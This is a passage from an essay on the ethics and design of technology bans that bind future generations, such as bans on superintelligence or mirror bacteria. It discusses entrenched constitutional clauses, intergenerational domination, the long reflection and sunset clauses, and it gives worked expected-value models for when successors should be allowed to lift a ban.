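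Dorf also describes Richard Fallon's defence of judicial review. American courts can strike down regulations but can't write new ones, which makes sense if overregulation is more dangerous than underregulation in some areas. By the same reasoning, if wrongly releasing a technology would be much worse than wrongly delaying it, a legislature has grounds to require more votes for release. This justifies making a ban harder to lift, but not impossible to lift.

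Structural rules are easier to defend than either rights or bans. If everyone knows when elections will be held and how long a president may serve, voters can spend their time arguing about policy, and a would-be tyrant has less freedom to act. Dorf therefore thinks that such rules can help later generations govern themselves. A technology ban isn't usually a structural rule. But if the technology could destroy self-government, or kill most of the people who take part in it, a supporter can similarly argue that the ban takes one choice away from later generations to protect their ability to make all the others.

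This argument needs good evidence of danger on that scale. Otherwise almost any group could claim that its preferred policy is essential to democracy.

### Clauses that nobody may amend

The strongest legal form of entrenchment is an unamendable clause, such as the one that protects human dignity in Germany. Tremmel reports that Yaniv Roznai examined 735 past and present constitutions and found such clauses in 28% of them. They most often protect a system of government. More than 100 constitutions protect a republic this way, and some protect a monarchy. Among constitutions in force since the Second World War, fewer than 30% of these clauses concern basic rights.

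The legal scholar Richard Albert, whom Tremmel also cites, points out that citizens and state institutions could not lawfully change such a clause even if they all agreed. Albert objects that this deprives citizens of the choice that makes a constitution democratic.

In March 1861, Congress approved the Corwin Amendment, which would have forbidden any later amendment that let Congress abolish slavery in the states. Too few states ratified it, and in 1865 the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery. If the earlier amendment had been ratified and obeyed, Americans could not have abolished slavery that way. Some of its supporters sincerely hoped to prevent a civil war, so good intentions do little to stop people from entrenching something terrible.

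The original Constitution had protected the slave trade from amendment too, but only until 1808. Congress banned the import of slaves starting on January 1 of that year. The clause was unjust, but because it expired, later legislators could end the protection by ordinary law.

In *Necrocracy or Democracy?*, Roznai sets out several objections to unamendable constitutional clauses: they strengthen the hold of the past, give judges great power over elected bodies, and may drive people to revolution by leaving them no lawful alternative. Roznai thinks many of these objections can be answered by interpreting such a clause as a limit on the legislature's power to amend the constitution that leaves the people free to make a new one. The clause then works as an instruction to refer the most basic decisions to the people.

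This helps only if the people can act on that right. Parliament might be unable to amend a ban on superintelligence, but voters might still be able to remove it by approving a new constitution in a referendum. That would be demanding, but later generations could do it. Without such a procedure, they would have to overthrow the government to lift the ban.

Tremmel calls it cynical to say that an entrenched constitution does no injustice because people can always revolt. Revolutions kill people and often fail. Tremmel gives the example of Iran, whose 1979 constitution declares parts of itself unalterable. Most people living there now were born after it was adopted. Millions of Iranians joined protests from 2009 onward, and the government brutally suppressed them. If loyal AI systems did the work of the police and army, even revolt might become impossible.

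Tremmel would at most accept clauses that are unamendable for a limited time. Portugal's parliament, for example, must normally wait five years between revisions of the constitution, but four fifths of its members can vote to revise it sooner.

### Release binds successors too

These objections all concern laws, but other actions can bind people too. If somebody releases mirror bacteria in 2030, everyone born in 2100 will have to live with consequences they never agreed to and cannot undo by voting. Posner and Vermeule's examples of debt and war suggest that a legislature can also constrain its successors severely without passing an entrenched statute.

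Jefferson's premise is also an argument against releasing a harmful technology. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may not cut it down. Jefferson was thinking about debt, but a generation that permanently contaminated the soil would also take more than its share of the earth.

*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes the related argument that officials in digital government can lock in technical systems that later publics can't reverse. Those publics then live under decisions for which they can hold no one to account. As a remedy, it proposes stewardship, which means holding authority in trust for people who are not yet there to claim it.

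A critic of permanent bans can reply that physical effects and legal commands bind people in different ways. Miners who exhaust a coal seam leave their grandchildren without coal, but don't forbid them to do anything. An unrepealable law against mining would leave the grandchildren the coal but forbid them to mine it. Tremmel defines sovereignty in terms of rules, so on this view people who release a harmful organism may do their successors terrible damage without governing them.

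The distinction is real, but it can't be the whole answer, because a legal power matters mainly for what people can do with it. If mirror bacteria were released, later generations would still have the authority to ban them, but a ban wouldn't stop the bacteria from spreading.

| What successors inherit | Can they refuse the technology? | Can they adopt it? |
|---|---|---|
| A released technology | No | They already have it, wanted or not |
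| A ban they can repeal | Yes, by keeping the ban | Yes, by repealing it |
| An entrenched and fully enforced ban | The decision is already made for them | No |

A ban that later generations can repeal lets them decide whether to release the technology, a choice they would lose if it were released now. This is a good answer to critics who treat every ban as an imposition on the future. But the argument does not apply to an entrenched and enforced ban, which may leave later generations with neither the technology nor the power to decide.

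A legal ban lasts only while living police, judges and officials are willing to enforce it, which gives later generations some protection. Released bacteria can persist without anyone's cooperation, so even a formally unamendable ban is usually less binding than an irreversible release. But if AI systems enforced the ban without needing anyone's agreement, this difference would disappear, and the law would constrain later generations much as a physical barrier does.

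In that extreme case, release and the ban both take the decision away from successors, so we can choose between them only by comparing G and H, not by appealing to sovereignty.

The number of other decisions left to successors also matters. A ban on mirror bacteria would remove one option and leave most of political life unaffected, whereas a release that killed most people would remove nearly every option. But a ban that needed constant worldwide surveillance would restrict people in many ways beyond those written into it, so an assessor should count the effects of enforcement as well as those of the prohibition itself.

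Judging a ban by consent alone gives an especially strange result if releasing the technology would cause human extinction. An entrenched ban could wrong billions of later people by binding them without their agreement, while extinction would leave no later people to complain. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, raise this difficulty for theories of justice that rest on duties owed to particular people. The people alive at the time of the extinction would have a complaint, but it would be odd to conclude that the ban was the greater wrong to the future, so consent can't be the only thing that matters.

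### A duty to conserve options

The international lawyer Edith Brown Weiss offers one standard for judging both bans and releases. Her book *In Fairness to Future Generations* (1989) argues that each generation holds the planet in trust and should conserve the diversity of its natural and cultural resources, so as not to unduly restrict later generations' options. She adds that each generation should also pass the planet on in no worse condition and preserve fair access to it.

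A release that wiped out many species would plainly violate the duty to conserve options. It is less obvious that a ban on mirror bacteria would, because nobody has built them and people can arguably conserve only what they already have. But the present generation inherited the freedom to investigate them and much of the knowledge needed to make them, and an entrenched ban that also suppressed research would pass on less of both. Brown Weiss also allows that new technology can make up for resources people have used, so a ban could remove a future substitute for something already lost.

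Brown Weiss's word "unduly" leaves room for judgement, so the duty doesn't require people to keep every option open. Simply counting options would be a mistake, because later generations lose little if they can't build a weapon that would kill them all but might lose a great deal if they can't make a class of medicines.

A repealable ban fits this duty best, provided later generations also inherit the knowledge to use the technology if they lift the ban. The duty is less helpful when the only choice is between releasing the technology and banning it permanently, because each destroys an option.

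### Domination across generations

Republican political philosophers say that one person dominates another by having uncontrolled power to interfere with them, even without ever using it. On this view, a kind master who never interferes with his slave still dominates him.

Some philosophers think earlier generations can dominate later ones. Patrick Taylor Smith argued this about climate change in 2013. As Schmidt and Barrett explain the idea, earlier people have uncontrolled power to influence the lives of later people, who can't do anything in return.

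If this is right, the present generation still dominates its successors even if it decides not to release a dangerous technology, because it could change its mind tomorrow. Some control on its power would reduce the domination, and a ban that binds today's governments and companies is one such control. The republican view therefore gives a reason to restrict the present generation firmly, but no reason to restrict later generations equally firmly. A ban that they couldn't lift would be another use of uncontrolled power over them.

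Ludvig Beckman objects that present governments can't rule future people, because future people can repeal or change the laws they inherit. Schmidt and Barrett report this as a reply to a similar argument about political legitimacy. The objection works well for ordinary statutes, but not for release, which nobody can repeal, or for a ban with no practical way out. It therefore leads to much the same distinction as Paine's.

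Time makes domination unavoidable, since earlier people will always affect later people and never the reverse, but how much power earlier people hold varies. People who leave behind a law that a majority can repeal have much less control over the future than people who leave behind an army of robots to enforce it.

### Whether high stakes create a right to bind

A supporter of an entrenched ban might accept all this and say that the danger is too great to worry about consent. Schmidt and Barrett discuss Ross Mittiga's argument that a serious enough emergency can legitimize normally illegitimate government powers, such as those many governments used during the COVID-19 pandemic. They expect most theorists to disagree, and they warn that a government that declares a perpetual emergency might lock in bad values or become totalitarian.

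More plausibly, high stakes can outweigh a lack of legitimacy. Even Robert Nozick, who thought individual rights permit governments to do very little, allowed that the need to prevent "catastrophic moral horrors" might override those rights. An entrenched ban could then be the right choice while still wronging the later generations who live under it.

Supporters of a permanent ban would have to show that a ban that later generations could lift would not be enough, and that the danger will last as long as the ban. An emergency in 2030 may justify strict rules at the time, but it doesn't give anyone the right to decide then that the emergency will still exist in 2130.

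## Compare the judgement of successors with our own

The present generation has reason to leave its successors a choice only if they are likely to choose well, whatever right it has to bind them. The formula for a ban that successors can lift, q × r × G, leaves out the risk that they will choose badly.

### Wrongful release in the model

Let f be the chance that successors lift the ban when the technology is in fact harmful (the *wrongful-release chance*). The ban is then worth:

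q × r × G − f × H

In the first worked example, the expected gain is 50 and the expected harm is 100. Suppose q and r are both 0.9, so the good cases add 0.9 × 0.9 × 50 = 40.5. If f is 0.2, the bad cases subtract 20 and a liftable ban is worth 20.5. If f is 0.45, they subtract 45 and the liftable ban is worth −4.5. An unliftable ban, which is worth 0, is then better, even though these successors would very probably recognise a good technology and release it.

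The two bans are equally good when:

f = q × r × G / H

Here the break-even point is 0.405. In other words, successors must be more than H/G times as likely to release a good technology as a harmful one (more than twice as likely in this example). Caution alone isn't enough, because successors who release only 10% of good technologies still fail this test if they release 6% of harmful ones.

The break-even point depends heavily on the stakes. In the second worked example, where G is 80 and H is 40, the formula gives 1.62. No probability can be that high, so a ban that these successors can lift is better than a permanent one, however careless they are. But if the possible damage in the first example were 10,000 instead of 200, the break-even point would be about 0.8%, and few human institutions make mistakes that rarely.

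Nobody will know f precisely, but the value of the ban falls in a straight line as f rises, so an assessor can use the average of the plausible figures. Someone who thinks 0.2 and 0.45 are equally likely should use 0.325, which makes the ban worth 8.

Waiting without a ban is no longer always best, as it was in the earlier result, if successors can make mistakes. Suppose that without a ban they would release 95% of good technologies and 30% of harmful ones. Waiting is then worth 47.5 − 30 = 17.5, which is less than the 20.5 from a ban with an f of 0.2. The ban delays or blocks some good technologies, but it also prevents some mistakes because successors must repeal it before they can release a technology.

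Doubts about successors are rarely a reason to release the technology now. Immediate release has the same result as leaving the decision to people who would release everything, good or bad. In the first example, with q and r at 0.9, the ban is better than immediate release unless f is above about 0.9.

### Reasons to expect better judgement

Successors will probably know more than we do. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz ask whether later generations could decide better than we can about settling space, which, like a permanent ban, would be very hard to reverse. To decide better, those generations would need better values, a better understanding of the consequences, or more willingness and ability to act on moral reasons. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think understanding and coordination will probably improve, and values and unselfishness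 might.

They warn that a little progress may achieve nothing, because people who realise that settling space would be a disaster still have to stop every group that wants to go. A ban makes it easier to stop them because restraint is already the rule. Successors who inherit a ban on mirror bacteria, for example, have to enforce it but don't have to negotiate it.

Better evidence is the most dependable of these advantages, provided research continues and records survive. It helps most where the main questions are factual, such as whether human immune systems could detect a mirror bacterium.

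Moral progress is harder to count on. Most people today would say that abolishing slavery and giving women the vote were improvements, but Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) gives several reasons to doubt that later generations will improve on us. We judge the past by modern values, so history naturally seems to have been heading towards them. The changes may also have had causes that won't last, such as an industrial economy in which liberal societies did well. And many reforms happened because the people who were suffering protested and organised, which the roughly 200 million chickens that people slaughter each day can't do.

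The last reason seems most important for a dangerous technology, because many of the people it would harm haven't been born, so they can't organise either.

Successors may also have more time to think and better advice. Forethought expects advanced AI to correct many factual mistakes and errors of reasoning, but a ban on superintelligence would deny successors the most capable AI advisers. Even with good advice, people who start from different values could reason without mistakes and still reach different conclusions, and their views could move further apart the longer they reason.

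### Reasons to expect worse judgement

Later generations may care about different things than we do. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think those generations are unlikely to want the exact opposite of what we would want, because there are so many other things to want. Indifference is more likely, and it can do enormous damage. People developed factory farming because they wanted meat, not because they wanted to hurt animals. Similarly, a generation that cared little about wild plants and animals might release a mirror organism that destroyed them.

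Such a generation might not think it had made a mistake, so f depends partly on whose values we use. Brauner and Grosse-Holz use the preferences we would have after ideal reflection, with more knowledge and much more time. These preferences are a fairer standard than our current opinions, but nobody can observe them. An assessor should therefore estimate separately how much of f comes from factual error and how much from disagreement about values, because successors could reasonably dispute the second part.

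Competition can lead to bad outcomes even when most people have good judgement. If 20 countries could each make mirror bacteria, and each had an independent 2% chance of wrongly releasing them, the chance that at least one did so would be about 33%.

Memories of the danger fade too, while the groups that would profit from repeal keep lobbying. In 1933, after thousands of American banks had failed, Congress separated commercial banking from investment banking. It repealed the main restrictions in 1999, when few people remembered the failures and large banks had campaigned for repeal for years. Economists dispute how much the repeal contributed to the financial crisis that followed within a decade, and some of the firms that collapsed were investment banks that the old law would have allowed. But the case shows how a restriction can lose its defenders two generations after the disaster that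 prompted it.

The reasons for a preventive ban are even easier to forget, because the ban may succeed before any disaster happens. If a ban on mirror bacteria worked, people in 2100 would have seen no outbreaks. They might credit the ban or conclude that the scientists of the 2020s had exaggerated the danger.

Enforcing a ban could also worsen our successors' judgement. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* argues that a global surveillance regime would create distrust and corruption that outlasted the pause. As evidence, Barnett notes that East Germans are still substantially more likely than West Germans to vote for socialist politicians, decades after reunification. This shows that political culture persists, but not that East Germans have worse judgement. Still, a society that had punished dissent about AI for 50 years would probably be bad at debating whether to resume work on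 it.

### Moral uncertainty and the long reflection

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom argues that we may be confused about what is ultimately valuable. If so, we should preserve and improve humanity's ability to recognise and act on what is valuable, instead of committing the future to our current best guess. Preserving that ability has quasi-option value, which comes from learning about ethics as well as facts.

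The argument counts against a catastrophic release, which would leave nobody to learn. It also counts against some permanent bans, since Bostrom treats permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches its technological potential, as an existential catastrophe. But the argument is conditional, because Bostrom wants future humanity to be inclined to use its powers wisely as well as to have them.

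MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have developed a more ambitious plan, the *long reflection*. In Ord's version, humanity first reduces the risk of destroying itself to a low level, then takes its time to work out what it wants before doing anything bold and irreversible. Ord suggested the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill once suggested perhaps a million years.

These periods seem less absurd if the future is long enough. Barnett cites Bostrom's older calculation that a utilitarian could accept a delay of over ten million years to reduce existential risk by one percentage point. If civilisation could last for billions of years, such a delay would lose only a small fraction of its value. Barnett replies that this assumes the delay wouldn't affect how good the eventual civilisation is. People who worry that AI could easily acquire the wrong values should also worry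 that human values will get worse over millennia.

The economist Robin Hanson (2021), in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, argues more broadly that many small local choices add up, within decades, to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. He says preventing all such changes for centuries would require something like a world government. Hanson shares Barnett's concern that people living under it would come to prefer a static world. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever. Hanson also quotes Felix Stocker, who asks why people capable of a 10,000-year philosophy project would ever want to stop.

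In an online discussion, *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, one defender of the long reflection answers that it need only forbid changes that are irreversible even in principle. Hanson replies that if we ignore how hard a change would be to reverse, it isn't clear that anything short of extinction is irreversible. Others say the alternatives, such as AI destroying humanity, would be worse than a reflection that never ended.

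In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of MacAskill's book, Hanson raises two further doubts. He argues that expert deliberation has done little to change values so far, and that any power strong enough to protect the reflection could impose its own values permanently. MacAskill recognises part of this problem as a "lock-in paradox", since people would have to lock in some institutions to stop anyone from locking in everything else. More recently, he has described a goal called viatopia. *Why viatopia is important* quotes him describing it as a society with very little existential risk, many moral outlooks and many futures still open. That sounds less static than the long reflection, though it too would need somebody to keep the risk low.

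Most of Hanson's case concerns stopping change in general. He accepts that slowing change in a few areas for a limited time might be possible, and a ban on mirror bacteria would leave most of society free to develop. But his warning about vetoes also applies to narrow bans.

### When bad actors hold power

Some writers think option value is least useful in the futures where it is most needed. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* disputes one argument for avoiding extinction, which is that later generations could always choose to end civilisation if it turned out badly. People in a dystopia would probably lack the motivation or coordination to do that, since otherwise their world wouldn't be so bad. The essay quotes Lukas Gloor, who adds that if thoughtful altruists are in charge, they will already have avoided most bad outcomes.

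Brauner and Grosse-Holz agree that most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, so they think the option to hold back from space has only moderate value. In their model, the value of the future has a 90% chance of lying between −0.9 and 0.9, and the option adds 0.07.

A defender of permanent bans could use the same reasoning to argue that successors who judge well will do little harm with or without a ban, while reckless ones would use any power of repeal to do something terrible. But this supports an entrenched ban only if the ban would restrain reckless successors.

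Suppose, in the first worked example, there is an 80% chance that successors are sound, with q and r at 0.9 and f at 0.05, and a 20% chance that a reckless regime takes over and releases the technology whether it is good or bad. A ban that successors can lift is worth 40.5 − 5 = 35.5 under sound successors and −50 under the regime, so its average value is 18.4. If the ban is entrenched but only the sound successors obey it, it is worth 0 under them and still −50 under the regime, so its average value falls to −10.

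If the ban could stop the regime too, for example because nobody still had the skills to make the technology, it would be worth 0, which is still less than 18.4. But if the possible damage were 10,000, the entrenched ban would be better whether or not the regime obeyed it, because even sound successors, with their 5% error rate, would do more expected harm than all the good technologies could offset.

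Gloor still gives option value some weight because later people may discover facts that change which risks look most serious. Gloor also concludes that some effort should go into preventing the worst futures directly. For a technology ban, that would mean protecting both the text of the law and the institutions that will make the decision.

### Commitment and flexibility

Economists have studied how much choice to leave to somebody who will know more than we do but want something slightly different. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) consider a person who expects to learn something relevant before deciding how much to save, but also expects to be tempted to overspend. The person should keep every option if there is no temptation, and fix the amount in advance if there is nothing new to learn. When both are present, the best rule limits the person's options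 but still leaves some choice.

They apply the same mathematics to a constitution that limits public spending. Let g be spending on public services and c private consumption, and let U and W measure how much people benefit from each. Citizens want to maximise θU(g) + W(c), where θ (theta) is the need for public services. Only the government learns what θ is, and it exaggerates the need by a factor of 1/β, which is greater than 1. (This β measures bias and has nothing to do with delay.)

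Suppose the need for spending, θ, is either 0.8 or 1.2. A government that exaggerates the need by a factor of 1.5 will want as much spending when it is 0.8 as an honest government would when it is 1.2, because 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. Its request for more money is then not evidence of greater need. If the constitution can only list permitted levels of spending, it should set one level for both cases. If the bias is smaller, the constitution can leave the government some choice. In general, the rule should allow less flexibility as the bias grows relative to the range of things the government might learn.

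When θ can take any value within a range, Amador and colleagues find that the best rule always includes a cap. At the top of the range, a biased government asks for more than any honest government would want, so society loses nothing by refusing. The greater the bias, the lower the cap should be. If the distribution of needs meets a certain condition, no other restriction is required.

The original paper also concluded that, with two possible levels of need, the best rule never has to waste resources. *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrected this by showing that "money-burning", which means deliberately making a choice wasteful, can be part of the best rule even with two levels, and also at the top of a continuous range. The intuition is that someone who has to throw away resources to get a tempting option will choose it only when the reason is strong.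 A slow, expensive procedure for lifting a ban could therefore be useful even if nobody learned anything from it.

All this assumes that outsiders can't check what the decision-maker has learned. Amador and colleagues point out that if they could, the rule could depend directly on the facts and temptation would do no harm. A ban could then end when an independent body confirmed a specified result. But nobody can list every discovery that would show a technology to be good.

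#### When to delegate

A related line of research, which Bengt Holmström began in 1977, asks when a manager should let a biased but better-informed subordinate decide. The simplest version has a neat answer. Suppose there is an ideal level of use for a technology, and that the loss from choosing another level is the square of the distance from the ideal. Present decision-makers don't know the ideal, so their best fixed choice is its average, and their expected loss is its variance. Successors will know the ideal but will overshoot it by a constant amount, the bias, so the loss from letting them decide is the bias squared. The present generation should therefore delegate when:

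bias² < variance of what successors know and we do not

Suppose our uncertainty has a standard deviation of 20 on a scale from 0 to 100, so the variance is 400. If our successors would overshoot by 10, the loss is 100, which is less than the variance, so they should decide. If they would overshoot by 30, the loss is 900, and we should fix the level ourselves.

If successors will learn only part of the answer, only that part counts in favour of letting them decide. Suppose that part accounts for 300 of the 400. The other 100 is a loss whoever decides, so successors should decide if their bias is below the square root of 300, or about 17.

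A squared loss treats too much use and too little as equally bad, which is unrealistic for a technology that could cause a catastrophe. The break-even formula is the better guide for an all-or-nothing release. The delegation result is more useful for a technology that people can adopt in stages, and it shows that a bias doesn't by itself disqualify successors from deciding.

### Do present decision-makers have the same faults?

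An obvious reply to anyone who distrusts successors is that the people writing the ban are no better, since they too face competition, lobbying and bad information. *The Long (Self-)Correction* argues that humans themselves aren't safe overseers of powerful AI, and that this is a deeper problem than a lack of time to think. That would apply to the people who impose a pause as much as to those who end it.

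We can test this reply with the delegation model. If present decision-makers are also biased, the expected loss from their fixed choice is the variance plus their bias squared. When both generations have the same bias, the squared terms cancel, and successors should decide if they know anything useful that we don't. So someone who objects to delegation only because successors will be greedy and hasty has to show that they will be greedier or hastier than us.

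Our successors might judge the technology less well than we do in some cases. A technology usually becomes cheaper and more profitable, so the pressure to release it may grow. The present generation may also be unusually alert to the danger if it has just studied it, and passing a ban suggests that it resisted temptation at least once. But legislators who act soon after a frightening report may exaggerate the risk. If they do, their estimates of H and f will both be too high, and both errors will favour the unliftable ban.

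The reply is therefore strong against entrenchment when the stakes are ordinary and a moderate error rate is tolerable. It is much weaker when the stakes are extreme. If the break-even point is 0.8%, successors who are exactly as reliable as we are will still be far too unreliable, and showing that we share their faults does not lower f. It does cast doubt on our estimate of the stakes, and the break-even point is so low only because of that estimate.

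### Errors over repeated reviews

So far f has been the chance of a wrongful release over the whole life of the ban. Successors may face the decision many times, so f can be large even if the risk at each review is small. If each of 50 independent reviews has a 2% chance of wrongful release, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%.

The total chance of wrongful release depends heavily on whether successors get better at reviewing the ban. If the chance starts at 2% and falls by a tenth after each review, so that the second review carries a 1.8% chance, the total over 50 reviews is only about 18%, and further reviews add almost nothing. If the chance instead rose by a tenth each time, because memories faded or the technology got cheaper, wrongful release would be practically certain by the fortieth review.

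If reviewers wrongly keep a ban, the next review can correct the mistake, but if they wrongly lift it, the reviews end and no later one can correct it. Over time, good technologies therefore get more chances to pass, but so do harmful ones.

Suppose that, in the first worked example, each review has a 10% chance of releasing the technology if it is good and a 2% chance if it is harmful:

| Reviews held so far | Chance that a good technology is out | Chance that a harmful technology is out | Value of the ban |
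|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% | 3.0 |
| 11 | 69% | 20% | 14.4 |
| 33 | 97% | 49% | −0.2 |
| 50 | 99% | 64% | −13.8 |

Early reviews add value because the ban is still likely to be blocking a good technology. After the eleventh, another review is expected to do more harm than good, and by the thirty-third, a permanent ban from the start would have been slightly better. If the 2% chance fell by a tenth with each review, a ban that could be lifted would instead be worth about 31.6 after 50 reviews.

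The 64% figure is pessimistic because it assumes the reviews are independent. Reviewers who rely on the same data and institutions will tend to make the same judgement, so a danger that one panel notices will probably be obvious to the next. If the reviews were perfectly correlated, the total risk from 50 of them would stay at 2%, the same as from one. But the same correlation would stop later reviewers from correcting a mistaken refusal.

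Even when a later review corrects a refusal, it can't restore what people lost in the meantime. If each review has a 10% chance of correcting the refusal, a good technology waits ten reviews on average, or about a century if the reviews are ten years apart.

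## Choose terms that keep the decision open

The people who draft a ban can raise or lower the learning chance q, the lifting chance r and the wrongful-release chance f by choosing an end date, a reviewing body or a voting rule, though they can't change how dangerous the technology is.

| Drafting choice | Effect on q | Effect on r | Effect on f | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A set end date | Slightly higher, if researchers expect to be allowed back | Higher | Higher | The date falls during a race, or renewal becomes a habit |
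| Lapse if nobody acts | Little | Higher | Higher | Deadlock releases the technology |
| Stated conditions for lifting | Higher, if they tell researchers what to find out | Higher if somebody can meet them, otherwise near zero | Lower | Nobody can meet them |
| A separate reviewing body | Higher | Depends on who controls it | Lower if it is independent | One side captures it, or it stops meeting |
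| A supermajority for release | None | Lower | Lower, often by more | A small minority blocks a good technology |
| An exemption for research | Higher | Little | Somewhat higher | The banned activity continues under the name of research |

Most terms that make it easier to release a good technology also make it easier to release a harmful one, so good drafters look for terms that change r and f by different amounts.

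### Match the terms to the purpose of the ban

People suspend activities for different reasons, and a term that works for one purpose may be useless for another. In *Moratoria for Global Governance and Contested Technology*, Herzog and Parson (2016) reviewed twelve moratoria since about the mid-twentieth century and sorted them into three types. Seven came from international diplomacy and five from controversial science.

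*Risk-management moratoria* give people time to assess a poorly understood danger and develop controls. The 1974 pause on recombinant DNA is the model case.

*Principled-conflict moratoria* arise when some opponents think an activity is wrong whatever its consequences. The only pure example among the twelve is the American suspension of federal funding for research on fetuses and embryos.

*Bargaining moratoria* prohibit acts that are tempting but would wreck a negotiation. In 1997 the United States stopped leasing drilling tracts in a disputed part of the Gulf of Mexico, because Mexico feared that American companies would drain shared oil from their side. A ten-year moratorium in a buffer zone followed. It was extended, then ended once the two countries had a treaty on sharing the oil, and leasing began in 2014.

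Evidence of safety can end a risk-management moratorium, and an agreement can end a bargaining one, but neither will satisfy people who object on principle. Such opponents rarely have the votes for an outright ban, so they look for allies who are worried about risk. The resulting text may promise a scientific review that many of its supporters don't intend to follow. If a ban's main supporters, when asked, can't name a finding that would persuade them to lift it, r is lower than the text suggests.

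Twelve cases are too few to show how often each type succeeds, especially since Herzog and Parson included only moratoria that took effect and that other scholars had already studied.

### End dates

An end date forces somebody to review the ban, which matters because public attention fades quickly after a law passes. It also forces a decision even if nobody has learned anything in the meantime.

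In February 1997, Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. President Clinton barred federal money for cloning human beings and gave the National Bioethics Advisory Commission 90 days to report. The commission had trouble agreeing on the ethics, but it concluded that creating a child this way was morally unacceptable, largely because of the health risks to the child. It recommended that Congress ban the practice for three to five years, with a sunset clause, and that an oversight body report on the state of the science and public opinion before the ban expired.

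Clinton sent Congress a bill to ban human cloning for five years, and several scientific societies adopted voluntary moratoria of the same length. Congress did not pass a ban. As Herzog and Parson recount, a stricter bill in 1998 would have made it a crime to create any human embryo by the technique that produced Dolly. Drug companies and medical organisations campaigned against it, and a Senate filibuster blocked it. Meanwhile, the Food and Drug Administration announced that nobody could clone a human without its approval.

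In 1998, California banned human reproductive cloning for five years under a sunset clause and appointed an advisory committee, which reported in early 2002. Before the ban expired, the legislature made it permanent and chose to allow cloning for research. This is roughly how a sunset clause should work, though the question was easy because reproductive cloning had hardly any defenders.

In July 2002, the President's Council on Bioethics agreed that cloning to produce children should be illegal but divided over cloning embryos for medical research. Ten of the 17 members who voted recommended a four-year moratorium on research cloning. Some of the ten wanted a permanent ban and accepted the moratorium as a compromise. The other seven favored allowing the research under regulation. Congress adopted neither plan. The House of Representatives passed bans on all human cloning in 2001 and 2003,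 but the Senate never did.

If Congress had adopted the four-year moratorium at once, it would have expired in the summer of 2006. That January, investigators in Seoul had concluded that Hwang Woo-suk fabricated the field's most celebrated result, stem cells from cloned human embryos. In August, Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto reported turning ordinary mouse cells into cells that closely resembled embryonic stem cells, and it did the same with human cells the next year. Nobody convincingly obtained stem cells from a cloned human embryo until 2013. The four-year term would therefore have forced a review too early for legislators to have much evidence, just as a rival method was appearing and seven years before anyone showed that the original one worked.

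*How to Make the Future Better* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2025) proposes a much longer period. Any major new law or institution, including one that governs the whole world, would carry a clause requiring reauthorisation after, say, 20 years. This revives Jefferson's expiry rule, and MacAskill thinks it most compelling where nobody is yet wise enough to know the right answer.

MacAskill's example is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. It began in 1964 under interim agreements. Talks on definitive agreements started in 1969, and those agreements came into force in 1973. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

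Intelsat is a better precedent for scheduled renegotiation than for expiry. Its interim agreements stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so late talks would not have interrupted satellite service. Its members also all wanted the service to continue, whereas a ban is likely to have at least one member who would rather see the ban end.

MacAskill also suggests that a law could expire after the world has done a certain amount of computation, since 20 years of AI-driven change might equal centuries of ordinary history. This rule would work oddly for a ban on AI development, because the ban would expire later the better it restrained computing, and sooner if cheating were widespread.

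### What happens if nobody acts

When the end date arrives, legislators may be deadlocked or busy with something else, so the drafters have to say in advance whether the ban lapses or continues.

Suppose there is a 30% chance that nobody decides anything. If the ban continues by default, those cases add nothing to its value. If it lapses and somebody releases the technology, both the good (G) and the harm (H) follow, so those cases add 0.3 × (G − H). That is −15 in the first worked example, where G is 50 and H is 100, and +12 in the second, where G is 80 and H is 40. A ban should therefore lapse by default only if the technology's good already appears to outweigh its harm.

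Governments may never reconsider a ban, even one that lapses by default, because renewing it can become a habit. The 1994 world trade agreement on intellectual property suspended for five years a controversial kind of complaint, in which a country objects to conduct that broke no rule but deprived it of a benefit it had expected. Herzog and Parson found that governments had kept extending the suspension without discussing the substance, and governments extended it again in 2024. Similarly, Congress has attached a ban on funding research that destroys embryos to each annual budget since 1996.

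Letting a ban lapse is most dangerous when developers are competing to be first. They know the end date in advance. If a ban on mirror bacteria were due to end in January 2047, a company that expected its rivals to start that month would have reason to hire staff and build laboratories in 2045. By the time legislators debated renewal, extending the ban would hurt the company's investors. Opponents could also end the ban just by stalling until the deadline. An automatic extension of a year or two would reduce the incentive to stall.

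#### The case against constitutional sunset clauses

The philosopher Iñigo González-Ricoy objects to sunset clauses for constitutional provisions that protect future generations. Such provisions work partly by letting people rely on one another over long periods. A government will more readily make sacrifices for a distant benefit, and voters will more readily support them, if they expect later governments to continue the effort. A provision that may expire in 20 years weakens that expectation.

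González-Ricoy adds that compulsory expiry can itself restrict later people, who may be content with the rule and prefer to spend their time on other matters than re-enacting it. A debate held because a rule is about to expire will probably also be shallower than one held because citizens have mobilised.

The point about reliance applies strongly to technology bans because each country's restraint depends on what it expects from the others. The complaint about restricting later people seems weaker, since re-enacting a single statute is a small burden compared with replacing a constitution.

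González-Ricoy would accept a constitutional convention that must meet at least once a generation, provided that the old text stays in force unless a proposal passes a demanding procedure. That procedure might include drafting by citizens chosen by lot and a referendum with a minimum turnout. Tremmel also rejects constitutions that expire, and recommends reform commissions at fixed intervals. Both plans require rules to be reconsidered regularly without making them expire automatically.

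A technology ban could use a smaller version, with a commission that reports every ten or fifteen years and a legislature that must vote on its recommendations. The compulsory vote is the important part. In the earlier example, where somebody proposes repeal only 40% of the time, guaranteeing a vote raises r from 24% to 60%. But it would also multiply f by 2.5 if harmful technologies were equally likely to come up for a vote. Compulsory review therefore magnifies the value the ban already had, whether positive or negative, and is a good idea only where successors can tell good technologies from harmful ones fairly well.

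### Conditions for lifting the ban

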